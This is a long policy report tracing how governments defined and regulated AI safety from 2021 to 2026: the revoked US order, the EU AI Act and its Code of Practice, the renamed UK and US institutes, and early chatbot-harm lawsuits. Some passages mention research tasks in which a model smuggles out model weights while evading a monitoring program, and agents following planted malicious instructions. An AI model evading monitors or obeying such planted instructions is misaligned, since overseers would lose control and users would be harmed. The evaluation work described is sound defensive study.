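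Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, wanted separate names for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair, because they are different problems. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, similarly advised people worried about deepfakes to say "deepfakes". Albergotti agreed, and asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions.

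Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint, replied that the narrow definition was the newer one. She said that academic researchers, and then the platforms' trust and safety teams, had established the field with a broad idea of safety, and that the British institute had tried to restrict it to technical problems with future systems. She had argued in *Science* the previous July that uncontrolled technology also endangers human rights and democracy, and that making AI safe includes protecting them.

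History gave both sides some support. Amodei and colleagues had concentrated on accidents in 2016 and set fairness aside, and Albergotti adds that until recently, researchers on bias and surveillance thought of themselves as working in entirely separate fields. The narrow camp therefore had a good claim to the phrase "AI safety". Nelson also had a good case that safety work was broader, because platforms and engineers had been protecting people from harmful software, under the name of safety, before most politicians had heard of AI alignment. But she overstated the British institute's narrowness. Its founding paper listed discrimination, privacy and psychological harm among its priorities. The institute was narrow mainly in covering only the most advanced systems, which left out the sort of software that might remove an old man from his health plan.

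Each side also suspected the other of a takeover. Yudkowsky guessed that people concerned with bias were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction to stop that work, though he gave no evidence of a plan. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, thought the confusion helped people who were obsessed with diversity and good at navigating bureaucracies. Nelson implied in reply that the narrow camp was pushing out people who had been there first.

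Albergotti's comparison with workplace safety is a sound argument against making one agency responsible for every AI problem. It is a weaker argument against using the word "safety" broadly, since Biden's order had a broad title and still divided the work among dozens of agencies. The warning about politics was harder to rebut because it predicted how opponents would behave.

### What the revocation ended

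Donald Trump's 2024 campaign platform accused Biden's AI order of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, along with many other Biden measures. Three days later he signed a replacement, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears in it only once, where it cites the title of Biden's order.

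That language suggests the people who feared politicisation were partly right, but a narrower order might not have survived either. The investor Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, had attacked the government's scrutiny of powerful models because he thought onerous regulation would hold America back while China advanced. The new administration also complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. These objections applied to the reporting duties, which had nothing to do with diversity.

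The effect on each part of Biden's programme depended on what it rested on.

| Measure | Basis | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models | The order, using powers in the Defense Production Act | Ended at once |
| Permanent rule on quarterly reports | A proposal under the order | Halted before it took effect |
| Safety rules for federal agencies' own AI | White House directives that the order had called for | The replacement order required a revision within 60 days |
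| Agencies' studies and recommendations | Tasks in the order, mostly complete | Still available to anyone |
| US AI Safety Institute | An office in the Commerce Department | The replacement order did not mention it; it lost "safety" from its name later in 2025 |
| Consumer-protection and civil-rights law | Statutes | Unchanged |

The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the repeal itself had little substantive effect because agencies had essentially finished their tasks. That is a fair assessment of the studies, which had already been written, but it understates the loss of developers' reports, which would have continued with each new model. Statutes that Congress had passed for other purposes still covered, at least partly, Harris's examples of discrimination and fraud. No such statute required developers to disclose their tests for bioweapons or loss of control, so this requirement,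 which addressed the most extreme risks, was among the easiest to remove.

*Key Takeaways* (Bipartisan Policy Center) had warned that later presidents could revise or revoke the order, whereas no president could have cancelled the 1938 drug law alone. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could use it to demand such reports again. Until then, developers could choose what to tell the government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped to write the Blueprint, told the privacy association IAPP that the industry had long argued that companies could adopt many principles of AI governance voluntarily. He said the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment" to test that claim (*Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*).

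## The European Union: product safety and systemic risk, 2021 to 2026

The European Union put its rules on AI into a statute, which no single politician could revoke, although legislators amended it within two years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act builds on EU safety law for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, based on the idea of "systemic risk".

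### What the Act means by risk

A company that sells lifts in the EU must show that they meet safety requirements and attach the CE mark, which declares that they comply. Manufacturers of riskier products must usually also hire a "notified body", an inspection organisation that a government has authorised. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, as it is for new drugs in the United States, but no public agency like the FDA rules on each product before sale.

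The Act applies this system to AI. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, has 68 entries but none for "safe", "safety" or "harm". The Act relies mainly on four other terms.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Risk, Article 3(2) | The probability of a harm combined with its severity |
| Safety component, Article 3(14) | A part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property |
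| Serious incident, Article 3(49) | A malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Systemic risk, Article 3(65) | A risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which can spread widely and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |

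The Act uses the engineers' formula to define risk, but its definition of a serious incident covers more than engineers traditionally have. If recruitment software illegally rejects women, for example, officials can treat this as a serious incident, as they would a death. The Act is meant to protect "health, safety and fundamental rights", a wording that gives officials authority over all three without calling discrimination a safety problem. It thus combines the separate names that Yudkowsky wanted with some of the wide coverage that Nelson wanted.

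### How a system becomes high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Article 6(1) applies to an AI system that is a product under listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside inspection. One example is software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger.

Other systems are high-risk because of their use. Under Article 6(2), these uses are listed in Annex III of the Act and include recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. Software that sorts job applications is therefore high-risk even though it cannot physically injure anyone. Its developer must check the training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Most developers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Outside inspection mainly applies to biometric systems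 such as facial recognition.

A developer can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite appearing on the list. This exception, in Article 6(3), resembles GRAS self-determination in American food law. But the developer must document its assessment before sale, show it to officials on request and register the system in an EU database, so officials can at least find out that the system exists.

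### Drafting the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Unlike the American laws on catastrophic risk, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and its articles do not list the risks to assess. The Commission's AI Office asked independent experts to specify these risks in a code of practice. Companies, academics, governments and civil society groups commented on the drafts.

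The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024. Developers who signed would treat six risks as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The entry on manipulation was broad enough to include loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The drafters asked for advice on what should make a risk systemic and how to handle AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

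The drafters received 354 responses. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed five weeks after the first. It listed five risks and limited the entry on manipulation to large-scale harm to rights or democratic values. Discrimination stayed on the list, with notes to exclude lawful speech and deliberate misuse. The drafters also published their criteria for choosing risks. They looked for risks that major international reports recognised, that a model's developer could assess, and that someone had already assessed at least in part. These criteria favoured harms that developers already had tests for.

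| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| AI that automates AI research | Required | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
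| Manipulation | Required, including misinformation | Required if large-scale | Required | Required |
| Illegal discrimination | Required if large-scale | Required if large-scale | Optional | Developer decides whether it is systemic |
| Privacy | Developer may add it | Developer must consider it | Optional | Developer decides whether it is systemic |

The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that the drafters thought a systemic risk had to arise from the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and that other laws dealt better with the risks they had made optional. For instance, an employer can discriminate with quite simple software, so the danger does not depend on an advanced model.

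CDT objected that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and that its preamble gives bias and privacy as examples. A widely used model can spread a bias to thousands of products even if the bias is not new. CDT also cited research finding that larger models processed African American English better but could show more prejudice against its speakers. If so, some discrimination does grow with capability. Other legal protections also had gaps. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems, which may come from a different company than the one that trained the model.

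The drafters had a reasonable case, since under Article 3(65) a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. But that wording does not show that discrimination always fails the test. CDT pointed out that the third draft of the Code was also oddly mismatched with the Act, which required developers to report serious incidents that breached obligations on fundamental rights, while the draft let them skip assessing the risk of such breaches beforehand.

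Many other groups objected too. In a letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations warned that the optional list would make the Code a poor model for later technical standards. They also cited a report that EU legislators had expressed "great concern". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in the drafting, said the text was moving further from the spirit of the Act. According to ActuIA's *Code of Good Practices for General-Purpose AI*, several campaign groups accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies, while the companies still found the draft too restrictive.

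It is hard to tell how far lobbying caused the change, because the companies did not all want the same list. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, repeated its 2024 objections to the selected risks in *EU AI Act*. It welcomed regular updates to the Code because they would let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defended regulating the underlying models. Its director compared them to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards because so many vehicles depend on them (Ada Lovelace Institute).

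### The final text

The Commission published the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) on 10 July 2025. The Code kept four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation", which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

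The final text partly answered the critics. Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. They must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and sexual images of children. But a signatory must fully analyze a risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic, and a systemic risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities. A developer could consider discrimination, decide that it fails this test and stop there. It could do the same with the kind of injury the fifteen-year-old suffered, although the mention of "public mental health" gives officials a reason to ask about it.

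The Code largely lets developers decide how much risk is tolerable. Each signatory writes its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, explains them to the AI Office and applies them before release. It must normally also hire independent evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that was on sale before the Code came out, in which case "safe" means roughly no more dangerous than what people already use. The developer must know enough about that older model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

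OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act, and may face closer scrutiny (Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025)). The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models in 2026 and will gain it for older ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

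### Standards bodies

Private standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail for the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and engineers need to know how to measure accuracy and what level is appropriate. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Act as product safety legislation that relies heavily on "harmonised standards" written by organisations such as the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). These standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning officials assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless they have evidence otherwise. Companies that sign the Code of Practice do not get this presumption.

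CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, gave the work to a joint committee. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and vote on the results. Employers usually pay for an expert's time, so large companies can take part more easily than charities. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Organisations that represent consumers and workers may join the discussions but have no vote on the final text.

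Company engineers know how their systems fail, so excluding them would produce worse standards. Their expertise is less relevant to deciding whether any discrimination is tolerable and, if so, how much. Legislators partly foresaw this problem, so the Act calls for balanced representation and lets the Commission write its own specifications if a standard does not adequately address fundamental rights.

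### The Digital Omnibus

The standards were late, so companies would have had to meet the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 without the technical detail. Legislators responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

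The delay lasts longer for some systems. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. American drug companies had a similar advantage in 1938, when Congress let existing drugs stay on the market.

The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not qualify. In a lift, for example, the definition covers the software that controls the doors but not the software that decides on which floor an empty car should wait. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component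 whatever its provider intended, though the provider still makes the first judgment about what a failure could do. The main effect may therefore be to exempt harmless software that cautious lawyers would have classified as high-risk.

Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission may drop particular AI Act duties where existing law gives at least equal protection.

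The Omnibus also adds some regulation. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual material involving children. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. In 2024, the Code's drafters wondered whether this harm belonged among the systemic risks, and in the end they only listed it as an example to consider. Less than two years later, legislators banned these systems outright, without having to decide whether the risk was systemic.

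The AI Office also gained power over many products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can inspect premises, order changes and impose fines.

### Product liability

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers compensation instead, replacing 1985 rules that were not written with downloadable software in mind. It treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

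Under Article 7, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Judges consider how the company presented the product, its foreseeable uses, its users' particular needs and whether it can keep learning after sale. A court decides what safety the public may expect after someone has been hurt, whereas under the Code of Practice the developer sets the acceptable level of risk.

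The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on a company's computers. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. For now, the Omnibus weakens the presumption based on safety requirements, because a claimant cannot cite a breach of AI Act duties that do not yet apply.

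The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. A job applicant unlawfully rejected by software must therefore rely on other laws, even though the rejection may count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

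The parents of the fifteen-year-old would have a better case if a doctor had diagnosed an eating disorder. The company might answer that the chatbot's advice was information, which is not a product under the directive. The parents could reply that they were suing over the design of the software that produced the advice. European courts have not settled which view is right. If the family's country missed the December deadline, the parents could not rely on the directive against a private company, although judges there would still have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

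## From safety to security: renamed institutes and narrower remits, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments wanted their institutes to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most of the testing continued, but Britain's institute stopped working on bias, and American officials began to treat some safeguards against bias as product defects.

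### The Paris summit

The international summits had already begun to drop "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023 was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, though *Our First Year*, by the British institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, still called it the "second AI Safety Summit". France then held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India the AI Impact Summit a year later. The newer names suited hosts who wanted to discuss investment and access to AI as well as its dangers.

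At the Paris summit, US Vice President J. D. Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that the United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity and did not address "harder questions" about protecting the country.

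### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced his institute's new name on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

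Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement recorded as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding paper, in which the UK Government planned to test models for biased outputs and systemic discrimination and suggested developing ways to check training data for bias. The paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope. Kyle could be right about what the staff had been doing, but only if they had neglected part of their original remit.

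Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit. He said this could leave unaddressed a range of harms that ministers had promised to tackle. He added that scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain showed how inaction might turn the public against AI. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also quotes the fact-checking charity Full Fact, which feared that the largest internet platforms would end up making decisions about training data that should be debated publicly.

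Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition that opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 of government money. Work on bias therefore continued in government, but with far fewer resources than the institute, which now has £66 million a year, early access to unreleased models and a large technical staff.

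### The American centre

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its other tasks include looking for backdoors in foreign models, helping companies write voluntary standards and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

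The word "demonstrable" affects the burden of proof as well as the list of harms. Researchers can show that a model finds software flaws by testing it on flawed code, but they cannot easily show that a future model will escape human control. On a strict reading, the centre need not investigate that risk until they can. Officials faced a similar constraint under the 1906 food law, because they needed evidence against a substance before they could act on it.

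Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then promised that the centre would keep AI secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), at Harvard, found the language somewhat contradictory, and a month later described the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as "more or less the same", because it would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with developers and act as the industry's contact in government.

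Each judgment fits part of the evidence. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using the kind of tests a safety institute would have run. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. But the centre also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which meant officials were making the kind of political judgment about a foreign competitor's content that they had objected to at home.

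### The "woke AI" order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples include a model that changed the race of historical figures, as Gemini had done in 2024.

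The order works through government contracts. If a supplier breaks the principles and does not fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. A supplier may be able to comply by disclosing the instructions it gives the model or the tests it has run. The order does not prohibit anyone from selling a "woke" model to the public, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate the private market.

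This put developers in an awkward position. If a company tunes its chatbot to avoid stereotypes about women, a trust and safety team would call that a safeguard, but a purchasing official might call it an ideological judgment and end the contract. The company could train a separate model for the government, at considerable expense, or change the one everybody uses. The order's critics could fairly object that neutrality is itself contested. Its supporters could answer that companies had been making contested choices for millions of users without asking anyone, and that a government may choose what it buys.

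### What changed in practice

The British institute has published enough about itself to allow a comparison.

| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16 in the first year | More than 30 in total by December 2025 |
| Technical staff | 23 in early 2024, with plans for 50 to 60 | More than 100 |
| Money | An initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute | £66 million a year |
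| Effects on society | One of five areas of testing | Two of six areas of risk research |
| Bias and discrimination | Among the founding priorities | Not an area of research |
| Loss of control | Among the founding priorities | Still an area of research |
| Access to models | Voluntary, with a plan to put the institute on a statutory footing | Voluntary |

The institute grew and kept more of its old subjects than the announcement implied. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The work on autonomous systems includes 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out another model's weights while completing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by a monitoring program.

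The AI Security Institute took up societal resilience as a new subject in 2025, the year it was renamed. Its societal resilience team studies overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market and the spread of AI-generated content, which don't sound much like national security. The institute also mentions chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm when it explains why it exists. The fifteen-year-old's conversations would therefore be relevant to its work, although it could respond only with research and advice.

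*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a "clearer, more focused remit", but its list of the year's achievements includes a study of persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. Participants discussed political issues with chatbots, and the methods that made a chatbot more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published work on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Chris Summerfield, whom the AI Safety Institute had hired to lead its research on societal impacts, was still a research director in late 2026.

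The change was therefore real but uneven. Discrimination disappeared from the agenda, but manipulation and emotional dependence stayed under other headings. In its latest annual report, the institute's parent department, DSIT, still calls the institute the world's leading government capability in "AI safety and security research".

By October 2026 ministers were also treating accidents as a security matter. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out plans to consider loss of control in a cybersecurity bill and to find ways of reporting near misses. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long collected such reports for safety reasons.

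The institutes' international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It had ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Countries that disagree about what counts as safe can still agree on how to run a test, though a shared method does not settle what result is good enough. The members went on to discuss testing methods in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

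### One word in Chinese

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so Kyle's change from one to the other would not show in a Chinese translation. In 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards issued a document on generative AI services that English translators have titled both "Basic Safety Requirements" and "Basic Security Requirements". It lists 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. Other risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

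The document also sets pass marks, which most Western policies on AI safety lack. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test its model on a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on one list, but no more than 5 per cent of those on another, so that it cannot pass by refusing everything. The assessment thus combines political censorship and product testing under one name. The same committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework* also covers loss of control, and its 2025 edition warns that future systems may compete "with humanity for control".

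The shared word makes it easy for officials to combine these subjects, and harder for foreigners to tell what a Chinese promise of AI *anquan* covers. But the Communist Party's doctrine of national security, which puts the survival of its own rule first, is a better explanation for the policy than the word is. Chinese engineers distinguish "functional *anquan*" in machines from "network *anquan*" in computers when they need to. German also has a single word for both safety and security, *Sicherheit*, yet German officials do not test chatbots for loyalty to the government.

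### When an issue becomes a security issue

Calling something a security matter can change how a government handles it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the best-known theory of this process, securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker makes a "securitising move" by declaring that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as a nation, and arguing that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. The move succeeds if the audience agrees, and the government can then take measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as censoring the press or acting without a vote.

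According to the theory, talking about an issue as a matter of survival tends to end debate, whether or not the threat is real. Its founders generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics.

Kyle's renaming meets few of these conditions. He brought in partners from defence and intelligence, but he asked for no emergency powers, and the institute still could not force a company to hand over a model. The research agenda leaves out all details of the work on dual-use science, but some secrecy predates the renaming, since Ilott and Leung had already withheld sensitive results. Biden came closer to an extraordinary measure when he used the Defense Production Act in an order with "Safe" in its title.

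Prime Minister Andy Burnham came closer to a securitising move in November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he warned AI could outpace human control and called on nations to defend the principle that people must always retain control over AI systems. But he proposed an ordinary remedy, an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that his government's Security Institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

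### The safety engineers' complaint

Some critics think the word "safety" began to lose its meaning before any government dropped it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuse AI companies and their allies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the terms of safety engineering without their substance.

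Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should calculate risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. A safety case then has to show that a particular plant, used in a particular way, stays within the limit.

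According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the safety target should be set first and externally, but AI companies reverse this order. They cite a Google DeepMind framework that uses a safety case to help set the target. In other frameworks, companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how large or how likely. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed as well. In cybersecurity it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds, whereas in AI it usually means trying to get a model to produce harmful answers. An official who knows the older meanings may approve a military system because the terms are familiar.

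They also argue that Vance could dismiss "safety" as hand-wringing because the word had come to mean speculation about rogue machines. In the same speech, he called for "reliable power plants", even though safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable.

The argument about vocabulary is persuasive, and a buyer of military software should ask what a "safety case" contains. The claim that loose language has weakened real standards has less support. The American military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, remained in force. Khlaaf and Myers West show that defence programmes evaluated AI by its general capabilities instead, but haste or enthusiasm for the technology, rather than confusion over words, could explain that. The two traditions are also less separate than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. The British institute's researchers use fault tree analysis to study how people might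 lose control of AI. The method comes from nuclear and aviation engineering and works backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

Their strongest practical point, which resembles Habli's, is that nobody can establish a model's safety without knowing how it will be used. But attackers choose their own uses, so a government that waits for a defined use will learn late that a model can attack computer networks. The government therefore needs to test models for this capability, without treating a good result as proof that a model is safe in a hospital.

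### Who sets the standard

Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that most of what the industry and recent laws call AI safety is really security, and distinguishes the two in three ways.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against | The risk that society will tolerate | A policy written by its owner |
| Covers | The whole system, including its users and foreseeable misuse | The boundary that the policy draws, often around one component |
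| Ends when | The remaining risk is tolerable, though people may revise that judgment | Never, because attackers adapt; the owner chooses when to stop |

Singhal illustrates the difference between security and safety with a gun locked in a cabinet that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, but people are safe from it only if laws, training and custom also govern the owner. AI developers similarly set their own limits for their models and check that the models stay within them. A model could stay within every limit while the people and software around it cause harm that the limits don't cover.

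This describes company frameworks well but fits the British institute poorly, even though Singhal cites its renaming as an explicit example of the shift. In the paper, "security" mostly means enforcing a computer system's rules, whereas Kyle meant national security, for which ministers answer to Parliament and voters. The institute also studies how chatbots affect the people who use them, which is well outside any boundary around the model.

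Safety is also less closely tied to society in practice than in the definition. American food law requires GRAS ingredients to be safe, yet companies have decided for decades which ones qualify. Singhal could reply that such a system does not provide safety in the proper sense. That is reasonable, but it means that neither word determines who will set the standard. The paper treats the three contrasts as tools of analysis, accepts that safeguards on models are necessary, and leaves open how well those safeguards work.

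### The case for a narrow remit

Defenders of the renamed institutes can reply that an agency with few tasks is more likely to complete them, and to survive after its founders leave office. A Conservative government created the British institute, a Labour minister renamed it, and Burnham's government has given it more to do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's executive order but kept the institute's main functions. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes its president, Brad Carson, who saw this as a sign of bipartisan support.

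The British record supports the claim that a focused agency can do good work. It is weaker evidence that the institute had to drop bias from its remit, because it took on labour markets and emotional dependence in the same year and managed well enough. Those subjects needed staff too, as testing models for discrimination would have. The political argument for dropping bias is stronger. Chris Sestito, who heads a company that protects AI systems from attack, told Axios that people might come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. A body that does not judge bias or speech is less exposed to that charge.

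Biden's reporting duties for the largest models were also narrow, but Trump still ended them on his first day back in office. Those duties were compulsory, whereas the two institutes relied on companies' consent. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung expected a law to give the British institute more power and independence. Two years later, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it still cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill for access.

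## Harm to users: chatbots, children and the courts, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, parents who had lost children, followed by legislators and state attorneys general, made injury to individual users one of the main meanings of AI safety. They had little help from AI policy bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can study chatbots that push young people towards self-harm, but it cannot order a company to change them. The parents went to court instead, and many of the American lawsuits depend on whether a chatbot counts as a product or as speech. A product's maker must pay for injuries caused by its defects, while speech is protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

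### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people chat with invented characters, such as a teacher, a celebrity or a figure from a television series. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had employed them before they started the company and rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

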